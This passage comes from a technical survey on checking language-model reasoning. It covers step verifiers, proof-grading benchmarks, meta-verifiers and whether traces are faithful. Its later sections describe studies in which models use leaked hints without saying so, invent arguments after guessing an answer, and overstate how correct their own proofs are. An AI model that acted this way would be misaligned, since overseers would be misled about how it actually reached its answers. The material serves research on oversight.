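The two sets also contain different solutions, and solutions with mistakes are likely to be longer and to come from harder problems. Part of the drop might therefore be due to length or difficulty rather than the repairs.

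The step-level test by Yang and colleagues does include wrong steps, but its F1 score also favours lenient verifiers because it measures how well they recognise correct steps. One verifier passed 99% of the correct steps, and 61% of the steps it passed were correct. This suggests that about 60% of all steps were correct. If so, a verifier that passed every step would have an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the published Qwen verifier.

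Leniency is a common fault in step verifiers, so it is important to test for. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), verifiers often give high scores to wrong steps that sound plausible. This is partly because even wrong solutions tend to have many correct steps before the first error, so the training data contains more correct steps than wrong ones.

### Tests with newer models

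More recent tests show that models have become much better at finding errors, at least in short pieces of reasoning. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) gave several models 100 artificial logic problems with 7 to 10 steps of reasoning. Gemini 3.1 classified 94% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 83% of cases. GPT-5 classified 87% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 58% of cases. GPT-4o classified 48% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 16% of cases.

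Other benchmarks also show a gap between judging steps and locating errors. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced single steps of verified reasoning with steps that do not follow, and found that judges had much more trouble locating the bad step than noticing that there was one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on difficult open-ended problems from recent mathematics competitions. According to the survey's table, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 86.5% on single steps and 70.6% on identifying the error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 83.4% and 52.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 called almost everything correct. The responses in Hard2Verify come from these same three models, whose developers don't release raw traces, so it tests verifiers on finished solutions.

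The evidence for long traces is thinner and less encouraging. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 insert errors into long traces, and kept 130 of them after checking by hand. They tested an error-finding system that reads the trace piece by piece, keeps a compressed memory of what came before and can use outside tools. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, the system reached an overall F1 of 82.3, but this includes unsafe content (98.5) and needless repetition (87.0), which are easier to spot. It found only 48% of the logical errors. With the older Qwen3-32B, it found about a quarter.

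This test doesn't cover repairs either. Before inserting errors, GPT-5.4 filtered out traces that already contained some. This filtering gives a clean starting point, but it also removes traces in which a model made a mistake and corrected it.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) also found that single models, including Claude Opus and Gemini, are poor at identifying defects in long traces. They had several open models give verdicts, discuss them and agree on a result. This worked significantly better and cost 8% to 16% as much as using a frontier model.

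Current judges can differ a lot when checking the work of AI agents, which work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar precision on software-repair tasks (61% and 66%) but very different recall (82% and 32%). On a set of command-line tasks, they were almost equal on both measures. A strong new model may therefore be a poor verifier on one's own traces, even if it has done well on a related test.

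### A paired test for repairs

No test yet compares a real repair with a false one while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Chi and Wang's method is a starting point. They take a correct chain of reasoning, replace one step with a false one, check that the false step does not follow from the steps before it, and recompute the later steps. The correct and faulty versions are identical up to the error.

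A test for repairs can use several versions that also share the error. The table shows such versions for the counting problem from the previous section, whose correct answer is 40. Every version starts with the four steps that traces A and B share, including the false total of 70 and the resulting count of 30.

| Version | How the trace continues | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | "Wait, I counted the 10 multiples of 10 twice. So 60 are divisible by 2 or 5, and 40 by neither." | 40 | Accept |
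| Unrepaired | "That is the number the question asks for." | 30 | Reject |
| Empty check | "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, that looks right." | 30 | Reject |
| Correction not used | "Wait, I counted the multiples of 10 twice. So 100 − 70 = 30 are divisible by neither." | 30 | Reject |
| Cancelling errors | "Wait, let me redo the subtraction. 100 − 70 = 40." | 40 | Reject |

The last version matters because its answer is right. A verifier that solves the problem and compares answers would reject the three versions that end in 30 but accept this one. The test also needs error-free versions, with and without a harmless "let me double-check", to show whether a verifier reacts to the wording alone.

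The versions should be about equally long, since some ways of combining step scores favour shorter traces. The position of the repair should also vary, with real and false repairs equally common at each position. Otherwise, a verifier could use position to judge a trace without evaluating the repair. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) found such a pattern in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Isolated early repairs often went with correct reasoning, while incorrect traces more often had repeated backtracking clustered near the end.

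The errors should include badly chosen strategies as well as slips in arithmetic, because most models in DeltaBench were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a bad strategy. Inserted errors may also look different from the ones models make by themselves, so it would be useful to include real traces in which a model corrected its own mistake, and to make the faulty versions by removing the correction and rewriting what follows.

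The traces should come from several models, because a verifier may judge its own traces differently from other models'. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1's score as a critic was 36% lower on its own traces than on other models'. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own responses but only 85% of the correct steps in GPT-5's.

Someone also has to confirm that each version is labeled correctly, and one language model isn't enough. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), GPT-5-mini called 19.2% of the steps in a set of AIME solutions wrong, while Claude called only 10.1% wrong. A verifier might look too strict or too lenient depending on which of the two supplied the labels. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested human readers on faulty traces that had been checked by hand to confirm that each contained exactly one intended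 error. It also asked participants to locate the error and name its type, to distinguish real detection from general suspicion. Critic models could similarly be required to name both the faulty step and the step that repairs it.

If a system shortens traces before judging them, the test should cover that stage too. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reduce each trace to the steps that influence the answer. This removes abandoned approaches, which should not count against a trace. But a summary might also leave out the false total or the correction, so that the judge could no longer tell some of the versions apart.

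### Which error rates to report

The results should include the share of repaired traces that the verifier wrongly rejects and the share of each kind of faulty trace that it wrongly accepts. A single figure for all faulty traces would hide differences between the kinds. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the repaired traces, 10% of the unrepaired ones and 60% of those with an empty check. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on sound traces and on faulty ones, is 90% if the faulty traces are all unrepaired and 65% if they all contain an empty check.

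Separate rates also help people work out how often a verdict will be right on their own traces. If half of the apparent repairs are real and the rest are empty checks, 60% of the traces this verifier accepts are sound. If nine in ten are real, 93% are.

Another useful measure is how often the verifier judges every version of a problem correctly. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 0%. For verifiers that give scores, testers can also report how often the repaired version scores higher than the version with an empty check. This requires no cut-off, and guessing would give 50%. The other rates need a cut-off, which testers should choose on separate traces.

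Finally, the test has to be large enough. With 200 problems, an acceptance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between verifiers could be due to chance. Reporting separate rates for short and long traces, or for early and late repairs, requires about 200 problems in each group.

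## Verifying the final solution instead of the trace

The simplest way to deal with a messy trace is to ignore it and verify the final solution. A final solution is usually linear, so one wrong step invalidates the argument, and first-error labels and lowest-step scores work as intended.

### The case for checking only the solution

Users read and rely on the final solution. Someone who wants to use a proof needs it to be right, regardless of how many bad ideas the model tried first. With hosted models, the final solution is also the only text that outsiders receive unaltered.

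A solution is also much shorter and tidier than the trace. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors connected in series. In the trace, the model mentions first thinking of the formula for parallel capacitors. It then calculates an error of 4.33 picofarads for the combined capacitance, tries another method, gets 6 picofarads and continues with that. The final solution goes from the series formula to 6 picofarads to the answer, 1.3%, in six steps. A verifier that reads only the solution doesn't read the parallel formula or the 4.33, so it can't mark the model down for exploring.

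Short, linear text is easier for people to label too. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to condense long traces into linear solutions, leaving out failed attempts, recalculations and dropped assumptions. Experts then marked the first error in each of about 40,000 condensed solutions. A 32-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 83.1 for recognising correct solutions on the researchers' own test, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. However, the summarising model may silently fix or omit an error, so if the user will read the original model's own write-up, the verifier should check that write-up rather than the condensed trace.

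Checking the solution still catches errors that comparing final answers misses. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier on a widely used set of DeepSeek-R1 outputs that its creators had filtered only by final answer. They estimated that 7.0% of the outputs reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### A procedure for solution verification

1. Cut the output where the trace ends. Open models mark this point, and hosted models return the solution separately. Make sure that the solution can stand alone, since a phrase such as "using the value found earlier" may refer to something that appears only in the trace.
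2. Check that the solution is complete enough to verify. It should answer the question, define its symbols, cover every case and give a reason for each claim that isn't obvious.
3. Judge each step in order. A step passes if it is true and follows from the problem, the earlier steps or a well-known result. Otherwise, decide whether it is an error or a gap, meaning a claim that may be true but lacks support.
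4. Reject the solution if it contains an error. If it contains only gaps, ask the model to expand those steps without changing the rest, and judge the new version from the start. If a gap remains after two or three rounds, reject the solution.

Here is how this works for four possible solutions to the earlier problem of counting the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5:

| Final solution | Finding | What to do |
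|---|---|---|
| "50 + 20 − 10 = 60 are divisible by 2 or 5, so 100 − 60 = 40 are divisible by neither." | Every step holds | Accept |
| "60 are divisible by 2 or 5, so 40 are divisible by neither." | No reason given for 60 | Ask for an expansion |
| "The answer is 40." | No argument | Ask for a full solution |
| "50 + 20 = 70 are divisible by 2 or 5, so 30 are divisible by neither." | The first step is false | Reject |

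Trace A would probably lead to the first solution and trace B to the last. Both traces contain the same error, but only one of the solutions does, so a verifier can tell them apart without having to understand repairs.

Gaps can be harder to spot than the ones in this table. The capacitor solution adds the measurement errors directly, which gives the worst case. The usual rule for independent random errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give about 0.9% instead of 1.3%. The solution includes no reason for adding the errors directly, so a careful verifier should ask for one.

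Verifying a solution also requires deciding how serious an error must be to invalidate it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found that proofs written by models often contain a small slip before the fatal error. They therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. *Hard2Verify* uses a stricter standard, counting a step as wrong if it contains a mistake, depends on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient support. That standard suits a competition, but for everyday use it makes more sense to send a notation slip back for correction than to reject the proof.

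### Do verifiers judge solutions better than traces?

Zou and colleagues compared scoring traces with scoring final responses in a pilot study. They started with 59,000 questions for which a Gemini model had written both a trace and a final response. The step verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored every step, and they averaged the step scores to score each example. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples with the highest trace scores and, separately, on the 1,000 with the highest final-response scores.

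The table shows the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models, with the number of problems solved in brackets. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Problems | Examples chosen by trace | Examples chosen by final response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 33.3% (10) | 36.7% (11) | 1 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 26.7% (8) | 26.7% (8) | 0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 77.0% (385) | 77.8% (389) | 4 |
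| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 39.4% (78) | 40.9% (81) | 3 |

Scoring the final responses led to eight more correct answers out of 758. The standard error of a single MATH500 score at this level is about nine problems, so another round of fine-tuning could easily reverse this small gain.

In the same study, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 random examples solved 422 of the 758 problems, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen by people solved 496. Models fine-tuned on the Qwen verifier's two selections solved 481 and 489. Using this verifier instead of choosing at random added at least 59 solved problems, while changing the text it read made a difference of eight. The choice of verifier also mattered, since a model fine-tuned on examples chosen by the older Math-Shepherd verifier solved 411, fewer than the model trained on random examples.

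The study also measures which examples are useful for training rather than error detection, and an example can be useful even if one of its steps is wrong. Averaging the step scores makes the results even less informative about error detection, because many good steps can outweigh a fatal error.

In a second comparison, the same verifier scored outputs by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 for 1,000 problems. Its scores for the two models' traces overlapped heavily, while its scores for their final responses were easier to tell apart. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that existing verifiers are more accustomed to final responses, which is plausible given their training data. But the comparison doesn't establish which model's outputs were better, so the verifier may have been reacting to differences in style. (The researchers went on to train a verifier that scores both texts.)

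The pilot study is therefore weak evidence that verifiers judge solutions more accurately. The better reasons for checking the solution are that it is the text people use and that existing labels can describe its structure.

### Verifiers that reason before they judge

A standard step verifier reads a step and immediately outputs a score. This may be enough to catch an arithmetic error, but judging a step in a proof can take as much reasoning as writing it. A generative verifier can do that reasoning because it writes out its analysis before each verdict.

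Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such a verifier, ThinkPRM. In one of their examples, one step of a solution is that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. ThinkPRM checks this step by working out that the cut removes three outer faces and exposes three new ones of the same size, then marks the step correct.

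Simply prompting a reasoning model to check a solution worked poorly. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 on ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves instead, and others repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of training:

1. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K.
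2. They kept a check only if it was reasonably short and its verdict on every step matched the human label.
3. They fine-tuned several reasoning models on 1,000 of these checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels.

The second step was important. When the researchers instead kept every check whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they got almost twice as much data but a substantially worse verifier.

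ThinkPRM beat standard step verifiers trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels, by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench, using roughly 1% as many labels. Both kinds of verifier were trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM also did better in other subjects. When the verifiers were used to select among several answers, it led by 8 percentage points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 on programming problems. The physics test has only 86 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions.

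ThinkPRM can also improve its verdicts by thinking longer. When the researchers prompted it to check its work again, its lead over the standard verifier grew to 15 points on 200 difficult problems. *Hard2Verify* reports a similar result for critic models. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120B's score for judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6.

But writing out the reasoning takes more computation, and the scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, which makes them less useful for ranking. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked a step as wrong, it was more likely to mark the following steps as wrong too. This does little harm in a final solution, where the first real error is enough for a rejection. But if the first "error" was a false alarm, later verdicts will seem to confirm it.

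### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the second check

Proofs are a harder test for verifiers because there is often no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a verifier for them that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
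- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't get full marks unless it also proves that result.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the verifier by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the ones with a high reward more likely. For a proof with expert score s and predicted score s′, the reward was

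R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the output had the right format. This leaves a loophole. Suppose that a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that overlooks the missing case, invents a fault somewhere else and gives 0.5 gets the full reward.

To close it, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check the verifier's criticisms. It reads the problem, the proof and the criticisms, and judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. Its own training data came from mathematicians who had graded such criticisms. The verifier's reward became

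R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Under this rule, the whole reward falls to 0 if the meta-verifier recognises that a reported fault is baseless. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier used to train the verifier also graded these criticisms, so the gain partly reflects that training.

Checking a criticism is easier than finding a fault, and the researchers used this to label new proofs automatically. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier confirm or dismiss any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the runs that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely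 replaced human labels.

Finally, Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward, and the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment count for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong.

For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The problems it fully solved were those with a proof that passed all 64 checks. This is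 encouraging but indirect evidence that the verifier is reliable, because even a mediocre verifier would accept mostly good proofs if the model was good at writing them.

### Why one objection can be enough

Kong and colleagues also accept a proof only if it passes every one of eight checks, a rule they call pessimistic verification. Suppose that a single check detects a subtle error 30% of the time and that the checks are independent. The chance that at least one of the eight detects it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A majority vote would detect it only about 6% of the time, because at least five checks would have to detect it. This may be why majority votes over repeated checks brought no real improvement in *Hard2Verify*.

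Running more checks also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, the proof has only a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of passing eight checks. With 64 checks, even a 1% false-alarm rate would reject almost half of all sound proofs. Pessimistic verification therefore needs a verifier that rarely reports faults that aren't there, which is what the meta-verifier is for. Checks by the same model also tend to miss the same errors, so eight of them will catch fewer errors than eight independent checks would.

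### How well current models verify proofs

*Hard2Verify* showed in 2025 that verifiers of ordinary solutions do much worse on proofs. It contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours to grade. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the verifier from the pilot study, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

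Better training data helps. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) obtained step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's language, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Lean then found the first step that failed. A second model judged whether the mathematics or only the formal wording was at fault. Of the proofs that failed, the researchers kept only those with faulty mathematics. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, which they used to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

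The table's first score column gives each verifier's F1 on ProcessBench. The other two give balanced accuracy on whole proofs, where guessing would score 50. IMO-GradingBench contains olympiad-level proofs graded by people.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
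| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |

The small model trained on PRM800K nearly matches the best commercial model on ProcessBench but trails it by 23 points on Hard2Verify and 28 on IMO-GradingBench. Without either kind of training, the same small model scored 37.1 and 53.8 on those two tests. Training on PRM800K therefore helps with proofs, but the Lean labels help more, even though they are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps that the process had labelled as mathematical errors and rated 26 of them sound.

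Kong and colleagues tested models on harder material, 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. When a model rejected a flawed proof, they also checked whether it had found the same fault as the experts.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
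| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If half of the proofs were valid, about 75% of those accepted by GPT-5.5 would be valid, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. Either model's verdict is therefore useful but far from conclusive. The last column shows that a correct rejection may come with a wrong explanation, which matters if the model then has to revise its proof. These proofs are harder to judge than average because the researchers selected ones on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. More recent models may do better.

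The prompt also makes a large difference. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested three published prompts with six models. The prompt that required strict step-by-step grading made the models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. This may be because a model checking one step at a time misses how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

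The same researchers called a model 12 times on each proof, sometimes with a general prompt and sometimes with prompts for particular kinds of fault, and accepted the proof if the model approved it at least eight times. This raised the balanced accuracy of the small Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, about the level of the frontier models in the study. For people who can't afford a frontier model for every check, a small model called with several different prompts may be a good substitute.

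### How a written solution can mislead a verifier

Skipped steps are the best-documented problem. In one case from *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. The verifier being tested, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both solutions.

Naik and colleagues found that this can happen when the verifier supplies the missing argument itself and then approves the proof as though the argument had been there. They also found a prompt that makes use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. For the same reason, in the procedure above, the model that wrote the solution should fill the gaps. If the verifier fills them, the user still gets the incomplete version.

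An answer without an argument is an extreme case of the same problem. "The answer is 40" contains no false step, so a verifier that only looks for errors will find nothing wrong with it. Such a solution can even get a better step score than a full one because it has so few steps. The completeness check therefore has to come before the step-by-step check.

A solution can also be written to persuade the grader. When a model learns from a verifier's scores, training rewards anything that raises them, whether better mathematics or smoother wording around a gap. The evidence that this happens is indirect. Before Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer to assess itself honestly, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. In *Hard2Verify*, errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to catch, and errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three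 solvers, were the easiest. The difference could come from more persuasive writing or from subtler mistakes.

One could separate the two by rewriting the same flawed proof in a plainer style and a more confident one, then comparing how often a verifier accepts each version. Until someone has tested a given verifier this way, it is sensible to delete any self-assessment from a solution before judging it, and to use a verifier that the model was not trained against for the final check.

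## What a correct final solution can leave out

A verifier that accepts a final solution has checked the argument in the write-up, but not how the model found the answer. A valid argument is enough for someone who wants to trust one answer. Someone who trains the model on its own output also cares about the habits that training will reinforce. Someone who oversees the model's conduct wants to know whether it guessed, copied or ignored a doubt, none of which a valid solution rules out.

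### Four ways the trace and the solution can disagree

The examples use the earlier counting problem, whose correct answer is 40.

| Situation | Trace | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace, faulty write-up | "50 + 20 − 10 = 60, which leaves 40." | "50 + 20 = 60 are divisible by 2 or 5, so 40 are divisible by neither." |
| Faulty trace, sound write-up | "50 + 20 = 70, and 100 − 70 = 40." | "50 + 20 − 10 = 60 are divisible by 2 or 5, so 40 are divisible by neither." |
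| Guess with an argument added afterwards | "It's probably 40. Now I need an argument." | Same as above |
| Doubt or shortcut left out | "A note in the prompt gives the answer as 40. I'll go with that." | Same as above |

The last three solutions are identical, so a verifier that reads only the solution must give them the same verdict. It should accept all three.

### A sound trace with a faulty write-up

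Checking the solution alone is enough to protect the user here, because a careful verifier will notice that 50 + 20 isn't 60. But if a rejection lowers the reward for the whole output during training, the model also loses credit for its sound reasoning. An overseer needs both the reasoning trace and the solution to see that the model wrote something different from what it had worked out.

Models sometimes do more than summarise the trace when they write the solution. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the conclusions of traces and had six open models answer from them. One altered trace, for a question about Tunisia, ended by choosing 39%. The model QwQ-32B also chose 39% when it had to answer immediately, but when it could write an explanation first, it ruled out 39% and chose 24%.

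Writing an explanation changed the answer in 16% to 51% of cases on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and in 5% to 22% on simple factual questions, depending on the model. However, the planted conclusions often contradicted the rest of the trace, which was a good reason to depart from them. These rates therefore don't show how often an unaltered trace and its write-up disagree.

### A faulty trace with a sound write-up

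A valid solution justifies its answer even if the trace contains errors, so checking the solution is enough to trust the answer. It isn't enough for training, because a reward that depends only on the solution is as high for a faulty trace as for a sound one that reaches the same solution. For oversight, an occasional arithmetic slip matters little, but frequent errors would make the trace a poor record of how the model works.

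In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers come with invalid traces. They used a program that generates school-style mathematics problems and records which quantities each step should use, so a simple checker can test every step. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems. The model wrote a trace and an answer but no separate solution.

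| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct formatting and arithmetic, and the error was usually a step that used the wrong quantity. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step that adds the wrong one still gets the right total, so a reader who checks only the sums will miss the error.

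Some of the right answers may be luck, because the answers range only from 0 to 22 and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The model is tiny, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about frontier systems. Still, the traces became less reliable as the problems grew longer than those in training, even though training did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning.

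A model can also recover from an error without writing down why. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) tested this by altering models' reasoning, and found that only some recoveries had a valid argument in the text.

### A guess with an argument added afterwards

If the argument is a complete proof, it doesn't matter to the user that the model guessed the answer first. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it. But checking the solution isn't enough when the argument depends on evidence the verifier can't examine, as in a medical judgement, because the model may have left out evidence against its guess. Accepting such solutions in training rewards guessing. An overseer also needs to know that the model came up with its reasons after it had decided on the answer.

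*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that models could write coherent arguments for answers included in the prompt, but were poor at working out the answer from a chain of reasoning alone.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B settle on an answer. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On easy factual questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the trace could. On difficult science questions, they found more evidence of genuine reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports similar mismatches in nine open models, most often because a model had settled on an answer and kept writing. Settling early doesn't always mean that the model guessed, since it may remember the fact and have nothing to work out.

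### Does training make the reasoning matter?

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether this training produces reasoning that the model needs and that others can follow.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut the trace off after its first k tokens and make the model answer. Let pₖ be the probability that the model then gives its original answer, and p_T the probability with the full trace of T tokens. Then

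CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model is already 95% sure of its answer after the first token and stays that sure, CIR is 0. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the trace and then jumps to 95%, CIR is about 0.25 with natural logarithms.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader can derive an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't.

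A high SR doesn't prove that the reasoning is correct, because the two results only have to match each other. A valid trace can also score 0 if it doesn't repeat a number from the question that the reader needs.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with automatically checkable answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On one matrix-rearrangement task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

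The researchers then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. On tasks where at least one had ended high, training with reasoning did better by 18 points. The model apparently didn't need to write out its reasoning for the first group of tasks, so the reward did little to encourage useful reasoning.

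On eight of the worst tasks, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1 after ordinary training. Fine-tuning the model on 512 traces from a stronger model before that training raised the final CIR to about 0.4 and the final SR to about 0.75.

These models are small and had no earlier training of this kind, and larger models may depend more on their reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without it. But the problem also occurs outside puzzles. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only the right chess move improved the moves but made the claims in the traces less accurate.

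Even a trace that affects the answer may be unreadable. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces in which they had scrambled roughly the first 30% of the sentences. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces.

### Which sentences change the answer

CIR gives one number for a whole trace. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of single sentences as follows:

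1. Keep the trace up to and including a sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Remove that sentence and let the model continue 100 times from the point just before it.
3. From the second set, keep only the continuations that start with a sentence of a different meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets. The more they differ, the more the sentence matters.

In 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or calculated.

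In one trace, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first calculates 20 bits, four for each of the five digits. Over the next few sentences, its chance of ending with the right answer falls. Then it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 bits. This conflicts with the first count, so the model rechecks its arithmetic and finds that it had counted a leading zero.

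The CIR method would miss the importance of the decision to convert the number, because it would make the model answer immediately afterward, before doing the calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, but studies using other methods also suggest that backtracking matters. Xiong and colleagues inserted misleading steps into traces and found that models usually took more account of a step when it was worded as a re-examination. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where their probes showed large changes in the model's expected answer. Those changes weren't necessarily improvements, since most of the reflections in DeltaBench were useless.

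### A doubt or shortcut that the solution omits

A shortcut in the reasoning trace doesn't make a complete proof less valid, so checking the solution is enough to trust the answer. A doubt in the trace can be more serious if it concerns something the proof takes for granted, such as the meaning of the question. Checking the solution isn't enough for training and oversight, because a model that copies a leaked answer can write the same solution as one that solves the problem.

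Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models mention hints that influence their answers. According to Young's summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the hints, with disclosure rates as low as 25%.

Young gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the trace and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

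| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
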